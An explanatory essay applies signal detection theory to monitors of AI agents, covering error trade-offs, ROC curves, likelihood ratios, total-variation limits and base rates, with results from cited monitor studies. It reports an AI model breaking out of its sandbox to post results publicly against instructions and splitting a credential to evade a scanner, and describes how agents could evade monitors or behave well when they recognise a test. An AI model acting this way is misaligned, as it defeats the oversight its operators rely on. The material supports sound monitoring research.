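# Combining independent evidence to detect AI misbehaviour: error trade-offs and base rates

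## Monitors, thresholds and the two kinds of error

AI monitoring means watching what an AI system does to catch conduct that its developers or users would not accept. It matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. One session can last for hours and produce more text than anyone wants to read, so companies and researchers use a second piece of software, called a monitor, to read it.

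Every monitor misses some bad sessions and flags some innocent ones. As long as the monitor uses the same evidence, its operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A second source of evidence, with mistakes of its own, might loosen that constraint. Judging whether it would takes some detection theory, most of which is decades older than AI agents.

An AI agent can misbehave in several ways. It may act outside its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, although the public benchmark's rules required results to be posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the enclosure that cut it off from the outside), then posted publicly on GitHub. An agent may also deceive its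 user, for example by handing over insecure code without disclosing the flaw. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes insecure code among its test cases for monitors. Or an agent may sabotage its task, for example by adding a new fault to a program it was told to repair.

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor's job in a way common to much of this research. The monitor receives the user's task and a record of each tool call the agent made and its result, then returns a numerical suspicion score. Sessions that score above a threshold go to a human supervisor. Because the supervisor's time is limited, the operator first decides what share of innocent sessions a person can review, then runs the monitor on a set of innocent sessions and sets the threshold so that only that share scores above it.

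There are two good reasons to score whole sessions rather than single steps. First, each step can look harmless when the sequence is not. The model in OpenAI's account once split an access credential into two fragments and reassembled it later, because a scanner had blocked the whole credential. Second, false alarms on single steps accumulate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps if the errors are independent.

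### The four outcomes

A session is either bad or innocent, and a monitor either flags it or doesn't. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Bad session | Innocent session |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 99 |
| Monitor stays quiet | Miss: 10 | Correct silence: 9,801 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100. Papers also call it recall, hit rate or true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of innocent sessions that the monitor flags, here 99 of 9,900. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither changes just because bad sessions become rarer.

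Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. In the top row, 90 of 189 alarms are correct, or about 48%. Because that row counts both good and bad sessions, precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are bad (1% in this example). This monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, but slightly more than half of its alarms are false, and that share would be larger at a lower base rate.

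The percentage of sessions that the monitor classifies correctly is close to useless as a summary here, because this monitor scores 98.9% and one that never flagged anything would score 99%. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, leaves percentage correct aside because that figure depends on both the quality of the detector and the rarity of its target.

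### Two overlapping curves

We can't simply keep the 1% false-alarm rate and ask for 95% detection, because the scores of innocent and bad sessions overlap. Suppose the scores of innocent sessions form a bell curve with its average at 0 and distances measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The scores of bad sessions form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right, and the tails of the two curves overlap. Some innocent sessions look alarming, such as one in which an agent deletes a directory because the user wanted a clean-up, and some bad sessions look like ordinary work.

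The threshold is a vertical line through this picture. The area under the bad-session curve to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the area under the innocent curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate. Where the curves overlap, moving the line left raises both rates and moving it right lowers both, so improving one worsens the other. A theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson shows that, in this model, no other rule using the same score can achieve a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate.

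The two rates of the example monitor are enough to work out how far apart its curves stand. A normal curve, the standard bell shape, has 1% of its area more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, so the line stands at 2.33. Since 90% of bad sessions score above the line, their average must lie another 1.28 standard deviations to the right. The averages are therefore 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61 standard deviations apart. This distance is the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"):

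d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33. The formula assumes two normal curves of equal width, which statisticians call the equal-variance normal model. The model is useful because a single number determines the whole trade-off, though real suspicion scores rarely fit it exactly.

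### The ROC curve

To see the whole trade-off, start with the threshold so far to the right that the monitor flags nothing. Both rates are zero. Now move it left and write down the two rates at each stop. For the example monitor, four of the stops are these:

| Threshold (standard deviations above the innocent average) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 46% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 70% |
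| 2.33 | 1% | 90% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 99% |

At the lowest threshold the monitor flags everything, so both rates are 100%. The ROC curve plots the two rates at every threshold, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. A monitor that guessed at random would flag bad and innocent sessions equally often, so its curve would follow the diagonal. A better monitor has a curve that bows further towards the top left corner.

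As the threshold falls, detection improves less for each additional false alarm. Raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% increases detection by 20 percentage points, but raising it from 1% to 10% adds only 9 more. Among the 9,900 innocent sessions above, that second step increases false alarms from 99 to 990.

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", where the receiver is a radar receiver. The theory came from military work on detecting aircraft in the Second World War. McClelland recounts that Wilson Tanner and John Swets brought it into the psychology of perception in 1954, in a paper on visual detection that grew out of research for the US Army Signal Corps. By 1971 Lee Lusted was using it in radiology to assess radiologists, their less formally trained assistants and proposed equipment improvements.

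The theory could be applied in many fields because it separates how well a detector can tell two things apart from how readily it raises the alarm. The first is measured by d′ and the second by the criterion, c, which psychologists use to locate the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies both measures to language models deciding when to act, gives the formula c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. For the example monitor, c is 0.52, a cautious setting about half a standard deviation to the right of the midpoint. At the 10% false-alarm setting, c is −0.52. The monitor tells sessions apart equally well at both settings, with a d′ of 3.61.

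The distinction is useful even for monitors that have no visible threshold. Yang and colleagues asked 22 language models for a plain yes or no on 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour. When the prompt also told the monitor to quote its evidence, it missed fewer safety and permission violations, but false alarms in that category rose sharply. That looks more like a shift of criterion than a gain in sensitivity. Fine-tuning (further training) a small model on examples of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had a similar but cruder effect, lowering its miss rate in almost every category while raising its false-alarm rates to between 64% and 93%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a related mechanism in language models that check other systems' work, where a longer record of steps may make the checker more likely to reject correct work without necessarily reducing d′.

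Across all 22 models, the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. This correlation compares different monitors, each with its own trade-off curve, and it is moderate enough to leave room for real differences in skill. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had comparatively low rates of both errors, while many others were worse on both.

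### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it, or AUROC. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting half. In the equal-variance model, the gap between two such scores averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is therefore the share of a standard normal curve below d′/√2, which is about 0.995 for the example monitor.

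The AUROC needs no threshold and, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out, does not change when the outcome becomes rarer. This makes it convenient for comparing monitors in the laboratory but a problem for operators, because it averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and almost nobody could run a monitor that flagged 40% of innocent sessions. If the false-alarm budget is 1%, only the leftmost hundredth of the plot matters, and that strip can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor could therefore detect nothing within the budget and still have an AUROC close to 0.99.

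Nothing so extreme can happen in the equal-variance model, where the area determines d′ and d′ determines the whole curve. It requires curves of different shapes. Consider two monitors that both have an AUROC of 0.95. In the first, innocent and bad scores have the same standard deviation. In the second, the standard deviation of innocent scores is twice that of bad ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the first monitor detects 50% of bad sessions and the second 16%. At 20%, the first detects 93% and the second 98%, and the second monitor's advantage at higher false-alarm rates makes the areas equal. Innocent scores seem quite likely to vary widely for agents, whose legitimate work ranges from drafting emails to rewriting firewall rules. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a model with unequal variances, partly because the AUROC does not show this difference.

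Gao's evidence comes from actual monitors, mostly probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). One probe predicted whether a language model would refuse a request. Retraining it to do well at false-alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false-alarm rate fell. Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would have meant keeping the one that did worse at that threshold. The result is exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test data, and a version for a 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

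A starker result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. A probe there had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of 38 bad cases. Some of that gap has causes other than the shape of the curve. The AUROC was measured on single attempts, while each case bundled ten, and the test fell two cases short of the minimum that Gao had fixed beforehand. The threshold was also stricter than necessary, as it produced no false alarms on the test data. Other monitors on the same benchmark had thresholds that were too loose, with false-alarm rates of 19% to 20% instead of the intended 10%.

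Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate is hard because it depends on the few innocent sessions with the highest scores. The most cautious rule sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of m innocent sessions. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is α, the chance that all m sessions score below it is (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence that the chosen threshold's false-alarm rate is at most α, this chance must be at most 5%. That requires 59 independent innocent sessions for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

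Gao tested a monitor for high-stakes messages that combined a probe with a text classifier. The test had 69 innocent cases for calibration, just enough for the 5% false-alarm budget. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of the high-stakes messages. Its false-alarm rate on the test was only 0.7%, so it missed some messages because the threshold was too cautious. On a fourth benchmark, where agents operate customer-management software through a web browser, the AUROC was 0.87. The 23 innocent cases for calibration were too few to certify even a 10% threshold, and under Gao's rules the monitor raised no alarms.

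## The limit belongs to the evidence, not to the classifier

Yang and colleagues compared language models as monitors on the same samples, so the differences in error rates came from the monitors and not from the evidence. A better monitor can improve a bad trade-off, but only up to a point. A bad session and an innocent one sometimes leave exactly the same record, and then no monitor can tell them apart. The more the records of bad and innocent sessions overlap, the lower the best ROC curve that any monitor of that evidence can have.

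### The likelihood ratio

A possible session record x has probability P₁(x) of arising in a bad session and P₀(x) of arising in an innocent one. The likelihood ratio is P₁(x)/P₀(x). A record with a ratio of 10 is ten times as probable in a bad session as in an innocent one. A record with a ratio of 1 is equally probable in both, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

Suppose a monitor can see only what an agent did to the file that logs its commands. The probabilities here are invented:

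| Record | Innocent sessions | Bad sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left the log alone | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Agent trimmed the log | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| Agent deleted the log | 5% | 50% | 10 |

Three possible records give only eight ways to choose which ones to flag, few enough to check by hand. Flagging deletions alone catches 50% of bad sessions with a 5% false-alarm rate. Flagging both deletions and trims catches 80% with a 20% false-alarm rate. Flagging trims alone catches 30% with a 15% false-alarm rate, which is worse on both measures than flagging deletions alone.

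If the operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor can flag every deletion and a random third of the trims. Those trims add 5 percentage points of false alarms and 10 of detection, so the monitor catches 60% of bad sessions. No rule does better within that limit, because deletions add ten points of detection for each point of false alarms, while trims add two and untouched logs add a quarter of a point. These figures are the likelihood ratios, and the monitor should flag the evidence with the highest ratio first.

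### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes rare in the long run, without trying to decide whether any particular hypothesis was true. A rule could reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. If the hypothesis is "this session is innocent", the first mistake is a false alarm and the second is a miss. Neyman and Pearson compared balancing the two to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, and left the balance to the investigator.

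Their lemma generalises the log-file example. No rule within a given false-alarm budget detects more than one that flags records in descending order of likelihood ratio until the budget runs out. If flagging the whole of the last group of records would exceed the budget, the monitor flags a random part of it, as with the trims. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) therefore attributes the best trade-off to a "randomized" likelihood-ratio test.

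The proof is short. Let rule A flag every record with a ratio above some number k, and let rule B be any rival that raises no more false alarms than A. The rules can differ in detection only through records that one flags and the other doesn't. Every record that only A flags has P₁ greater than k times P₀. Every record that only B flags has P₁ no greater than k times P₀. Adding up the differences gives:

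detection rate of A − detection rate of B ≥ k × (false-alarm rate of A − false-alarm rate of B)

The right-hand side can't be negative, because B raises no more false alarms than A. So B can't detect more than A.

The diminishing returns along a ROC curve also follow from the lemma. The slope of the best curve is the likelihood ratio of the records that the monitor is just starting to flag, and that ratio falls as the threshold decreases. In the log-file example, the curve has three straight pieces with slopes of 10, 2 and 0.25.

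The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states the result for a simple hypothesis against a simple alternative, where both probability distributions are fully specified. This makes the result hard to apply directly, because nobody has the full distribution of agents' records, innocent or bad. Bad records also include sabotage, deception and trespass, which leave different traces, so P₁ depends on how common each of them is, and the limit changes with the mixture.

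The monitored system can also change the limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) makes this point about detectors of machine-written text. An adversary can use a more advanced language model to imitate human writing, which brings the distributions of human and machine text closer together. Similarly, an agent that learned to trim logs instead of deleting them would make its misbehaviour harder for the monitor in the example to distinguish from normal behaviour.

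### Reprocessing the same observation

Much of the recent mathematics on this limit comes from privacy research, where the aim is to make detection fail. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a set of people so that an attacker can barely tell whether any one person's record was in the data. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) define it by the attacker's best possible trade-off between the two errors, and prove that no processing of the published output can improve that trade-off.

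The lemma also applies when a program first turns the session record into a summary, a score or a list of suspicious steps, and a monitor then applies a rule to the result. The program and the rule together form a rule for the original record, and the lemma covers every such rule. Randomness in the program doesn't change this, since a coin toss that doesn't depend on the session carries no information about it.

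Processing the record can easily make detection worse. Suppose a summariser reports only whether the agent touched the log, merging trims with deletions. That report appears in 20% of innocent sessions and 80% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. An operator who allows 20% of innocent sessions to be flagged loses nothing. If the limit is 5%, the monitor can flag only a random quarter of the touched logs, so it catches 20% of bad sessions, compared with 50% from the original record. A summary can therefore look harmless when tested at a generous threshold but miss many more bad sessions at the strict threshold the operator means to use.

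David Blackwell proved a converse in 1950, which *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) treats as central to the subject. If one evidence source has a best curve at least as good as another's at every false-alarm rate, then some randomised processing of the better source reproduces the worse one exactly. If the two curves cross, neither source is a degraded copy of the other. The whole curve therefore fully describes how well a source separates the two cases, and any single number taken from it can lose information.

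### The total-variation bound

The most convenient of those numbers is the total-variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ assign to the same set of records. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no record in common.

The records that a monitor flags form such a set. Its probability under P₁ is the detection rate and its probability under P₀ is the false-alarm rate, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.3 and the operator accepts 1% false alarms, the monitor can detect at most 31% of bad sessions.

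Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent sessions that the monitor leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = ½ (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) = ½ + ½ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Replacing the last bracket with its maximum gives the bound:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

A monitor reaches the limit by flagging every record with a likelihood ratio above 1. In the log-file example, those records are the trims and deletions, which account for 80% of bad sessions and 20% of innocent ones. The total variation distance is therefore 0.60, and the best balanced accuracy is 80%. A monitor that gives every session the same verdict scores 50%.

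Dong and colleagues give an equivalent inequality, in which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to at least 1 − TV. They describe it as a rough constraint, and detection can indeed change a lot while TV stays the same. The summariser cut detection at a 5% false-alarm rate from 50% to 20%, but TV stayed at 0.60, so balanced accuracy stayed at 80%.

A bound of this kind set off a dispute in 2023 about detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proved that no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a TV of at least about 0.55. The measured distance shrank as language models improved, so the outlook for detectors seemed poor.

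*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) answered that a detector may have more than one text to go on. If it sees n independent texts from one source, the relevant distance is between collections of n human texts and n AI texts. That distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided that single human and AI texts differ at all. This result is compatible with the limit on one text, because the extra texts are extra evidence. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey, keeps the original formula and replaces the distance for one text with the distance for n texts.

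### Unused evidence and missing evidence

A monitor can improve by making better use of the evidence it already has until it reaches the limit set by that evidence. After that, it can improve only if someone gives it new evidence, which raises the limit.

A larger monitor model normally gets closer to the limit set by the evidence without changing that limit. For example, it might recognise that a package name in the record imitates the name of a popular library, where a smaller model would classify the installation as routine. Letting the monitor download and run the package raises the limit, because it provides evidence that wasn't in the record. A small model with that access could have a higher limit than a large one without it.

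Better prompts, like larger models, mostly help a classifier use the evidence it already has. For example, an instruction to look for credentials in the agent's commands directs the classifier to evidence already in the record. But a prompt that lists the directories the user allowed the agent to edit adds new evidence if the record didn't already include that information.

Averaging repeated verdicts is easier to misjudge, because five verdicts look like five pieces of evidence. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one monitor can score the same session differently on different passes. Averaging reduces this noise from the monitor but adds no evidence about the session.

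Vision researchers separate the two sources of variation in people's judgements by showing them the same thing twice. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, observers judged 25 stimuli and then the same 25 again in shuffled order. How much noise came from the observer could be estimated from the share of repeated judgements that agreed and the share that were correct. An operator could test a monitor the same way before adding passes.

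Suppose a monitor would have a d′ of 2 without its own noise, and that this noise is as large as the variation between sessions. A single verdict then has a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41. Averaging four independent passes raises d′ to 2/√1.25, or 1.79, but more passes can never raise it above 2. If the monitor misinterprets a command the same way on every pass, averaging doesn't remove the error.

Medical-imaging researchers measure how much of the available evidence a human observer uses. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* divides the observer's sensitivity by that of an ideal observer and squares the result. An observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 has an efficiency of 25% if the ideal observer's is 3. Researchers can work out the ideal observer's score for simulated images, but nobody can do so for real agents. If a new prompt improves a monitor's results on the same records,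 the monitor wasn't using all the evidence before. If the results don't improve, the monitor may be at its limit, or the new prompt may not have helped it use the remaining evidence.

### How far below the limit do monitors fall?

Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026), a single-author preprint, avoids this problem by constructing a task with a known TV. Several customers share one AI service. A customer asks for a value from its own records, and the service answers. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks the answer. In a clean session the value belongs to that customer, and in a leak it depends on another customer's private data. Xu can vary how visible the leak is. At a TV of 0, leaked and genuine values look alike. At a TV of 1, the leaked value is always of the wrong type for the field, and a 20-line program that checks for this scores 100%.

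Nine language-model monitors averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy at a TV of 1, and the best reached 70%. Some of the stronger models were among the worst monitors because they classified almost every session the same way. Xu found no relation between a model's general capability and its shortfall, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with both prompts, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0, they stayed at chance, with 50.3% before the change and 49.2% after, as the bound requires. So most of the shortfall came from evidence the models didn't use until prompted. The remaining 16 points are still unexplained.

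I would not read the 60.9% as typical of monitors in use.

Xu capped most replies at 40 tokens (word fragments), which left little room for reasoning, and the monitors included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A newer model with more room to reason might close much of the gap without the hint.

A control experiment complicates the distinction between unused and missing evidence. Xu again set TV to 1, so a monitor could in theory still score 100%, but this time the leaked value had the right type and differed from innocent values only in which plausible value it was. The type-checking program scored 50.0% and the language models 49.8%. Both had the evidence, but using it required knowing which values innocent sessions produce, and general knowledge doesn't include that. A monitor could presumably learn this from labelled past sessions.

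### A second run

The rest of Xu's study concerns leaks that one session can't reveal at all. With TV at 0, a monitor needs something from outside the session. The operator can give it the customer's true stored value to check the answer against, or can run the same request again with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changes too. Xu varied what the monitor had to compare and whether the prompt included an explicit rule for comparing it. These are the average balanced accuracies:

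| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | – |
| One run and an imagined second run | – | 50.4% |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run only reprocesses the evidence a monitor already has, so the theory predicts chance performance. The monitors performed at chance because they mostly repeated the value they had just seen, then took the match as grounds to approve the session. Their imagined value matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible values. Actually executing a second run supplied the missing evidence, but without the rule the monitors failed to use much of it.

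These results depend on the single run containing no clue, but in an earlier version of Xu's study it did contain one. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one, so a monitor could beat chance by distrusting large values. Two language-model judges had still certified all 40 sets of values as impossible to tell apart. Correcting the problem overturned three findings. For example, the result for models with the true stored value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%.

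More runs help when the leaked value can match the original by chance. With four equally likely values, the chance that k runs all agree despite a leak is 4^(1−k), or one in four for two runs and one in 64 for four. Monitors that compared only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight, all within one percentage point of the calculated best. Detecting a leak takes more runs if the other customer's data shifts the answers only slightly. Halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

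Deciding what to compare was harder. Responses can differ between runs for harmless reasons, and a leak can appear in a detail other than the requested value. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere, and flagged 0.9% of clean sessions. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. GPT-4o's results fell between these because it did not literally follow the rule to compare everything. It caught 40% of the leaks elsewhere and flagged 6% of clean sessions.

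Xu's formula for a simplified case suggests that comparing only some of a response's details improves accuracy too little to make the method work. Suppose a response has m details, a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and each varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that compares s of the details has a balanced accuracy of ½[1 + (s/m)(1 − q)^s]. With 20 details and a 10% chance of harmless variation in each, comparing one gives 52%, comparing all of them gives 56%, and comparing nine or ten gives the best result, 59%. The formula assumes that the monitor blocks on any difference, so a monitor that could recognise harmless variation might do better.

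The benefit of a second run also varied with the kind of misbehaviour. Xu built a similar test for sycophancy, in which the second run reversed the user's stated opinion. The monitors again scored at chance with one run, and averaged 83.9% with two runs and a rule. But GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, stayed at about 50%, and the rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. On longer sessions, two of seven models lost up to 39 points while the others held steady or improved.

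The tasks are artificial, although Xu repeated the leak test on output from a real vulnerability in server software and got similar results. To replay a request, the operator must also be able to recreate the original conditions and change only one of them. This may be impossible if the agent has already sent emails or altered a database. A system that recognises the second run as a test could also behave well during it, falsely reassuring the operator.

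## How the rarity of misbehaviour sets the cost of false alarms

Balanced accuracy, the metric Xu uses, rates monitors as if half of all sessions were bad. For the operator of a working agent, the share is presumably far smaller. If only one session in 10,000 contained a leak, about 99% of alarms would be false, even for Xu's monitors with a 99.7% detection rate and a 0.9% false alarm rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

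That figure comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a base rate of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9 that a session is bad. An alarm multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds that a flagged session is bad = base rate/(1 − base rate) × detection rate/false-alarm rate

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of an alarm.

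Counting sessions gives the same rule. Among N sessions, the monitor correctly flags N × base rate × detection rate, and wrongly flags N × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate. Dividing the first count by the second gives the right-hand side of the formula. Precision equals these odds divided by one plus the odds.

The example monitor, which detects 90% of bad sessions and flags 1% of innocent ones, has a likelihood ratio of 90. Its precision depends heavily on the base rate:

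| Base rate | Odds before an alarm | Odds after an alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1.1 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |

Suppose the monitor checks a million sessions at the lowest of these rates. It catches 90 of the 100 bad sessions and raises 9,999 false alarms. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, the review takes about 1,680 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Reviewers spend almost all of that time on sessions without misbehaviour, and the total averages nearly 19 hours for each bad session caught.

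### How strong an alarm has to be

The same formula shows how strong the evidence from an alarm must be. For half of all alarms to be correct, the odds of misbehaviour after an alarm must be 1 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that requires a likelihood ratio of 9,999, which is 111 times the example monitor's ratio.

One way to reach this target is to keep detection at 90% and cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.009%. In the equal-variance normal model, this requires a d′ of about 5.0, but the monitor's is 3.61. The monitor would need better evidence or a much better way of using the evidence it has. A second source could supply the missing factor of 111 if its errors were independent of the monitor's.

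The other way is to raise the threshold and accept more misses. With the threshold set 3.97 standard deviations above the average for innocent sessions, the monitor flags 0.0036% of innocent sessions and 36% of bad ones. In the million sessions, it raises 36 correct alarms and 36 false ones, which take 12 hours to review. But it now misses 64 bad sessions instead of 10.

This calculation assumes that scores follow a normal curve far into its tail, where real scores are least likely to do so. Checking the threshold on real data would be laborious, because certifying a false-alarm rate of 0.0036% takes about 83,000 innocent sessions, by the same rule that required 299 for a rate of 1%.

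### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Missing a stolen credential may do far more damage than wasting ten minutes of a reviewer's time. An operator who can roughly estimate both harms can work out how much evidence to require for an alarm, without assuming that half the alarms should be correct.

Take a session that the monitor has just scored. If the operator responds and the session is innocent, the response is wasted. If the operator lets the session pass and it is bad, the operator bears the cost of a miss. Responding is cheaper on average when the odds that the session is bad exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Putting Bayes' rule in place of the odds gives a threshold for the evidence:

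flag when likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate)/(base rate) × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the required likelihood ratio is 9,999 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to about 10.

This likelihood ratio belongs to the individual session's score. Alarms as a group have a higher ratio, because many flagged sessions score well above the threshold. In the normal model, the rule gives the example monitor these results over a million sessions, 100 of them bad:

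| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio required | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 23 | 7 | 77% |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 88 | 7,300 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 96 | 35,600 | 0.3% |

Low precision alone doesn't show that a threshold is wrong. In the third row, nearly 99% of alarms are false, but no other threshold would cost the operator less.

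The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the operator does about it. Suppose a miss costs $10,000. The other amounts below are equally invented:

| Response to an alarm | Cost if the session is innocent | Likelihood ratio required at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a detailed log | $0.01 | 0.01 |
| Have a person review the session for ten minutes | $10 | 10 |
| Block the session | $500 | 500 |

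A required likelihood ratio below 1 means that logging is worthwhile even when the evidence leans towards innocence. Blocking destroys useful work if the alarm is false, so it needs much stronger evidence. An operator can use all three responses with the same monitor, each at its own threshold.

The table overstates the value of the cheaper responses, because it is calculated as if each would save the full $10,000. A log prevents nothing by itself, although it lets someone investigate later. A review may finish after the agent has sent the data or deleted the files, and blocking saves the money only if the alarm comes before the damage. The cost of a miss in the formula should be only the loss that the response would have prevented, so a slow response needs stronger evidence than the table shows.

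People often set their thresholds without such a calculation. McClelland suggests that a widely publicised mistake pushes them towards the opposite mistake. In 1987, the crew of the USS Stark judged that an Iraqi jet was not hostile, and the jet fired missiles that killed 37 sailors. The next year, the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm.

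### Drug users, intruders and spies

The base-rate problem predates AI agents. In 1955, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned that a test can separate two groups better than chance and still lead to more wrong decisions than assuming everyone belongs to the more common group.

In an example from McClelland, a company tests 1,000 employees, 20 of whom use drugs. The test catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 19 users and 49 other people. Only 28% of the people it flags use drugs. The test also misses one user, so it makes 50 mistakes in total, compared with 20 if the company had declared everyone clean.

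That comparison treats a missed user and a false accusation as equally bad. The test catches 19 users who would otherwise be missed, but it also leads to 49 false accusations, so it is better than no test if a missed user harms the company more than about 2.6 times as much as a false accusation.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the argument to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. For the example monitor, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, would increase precision to 8.3%.

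The best-known table on the subject concerns lie detectors. The US government used polygraph tests to screen employees at its nuclear laboratories for spies. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and worked out the results at two thresholds. The last two columns follow from the committee's counts:

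| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Likelihood ratio of failing | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 4.9% |

At the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council committee assumed an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which it considered better than polygraphs could achieve in screening. It found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies, where conditions favour the test, and judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

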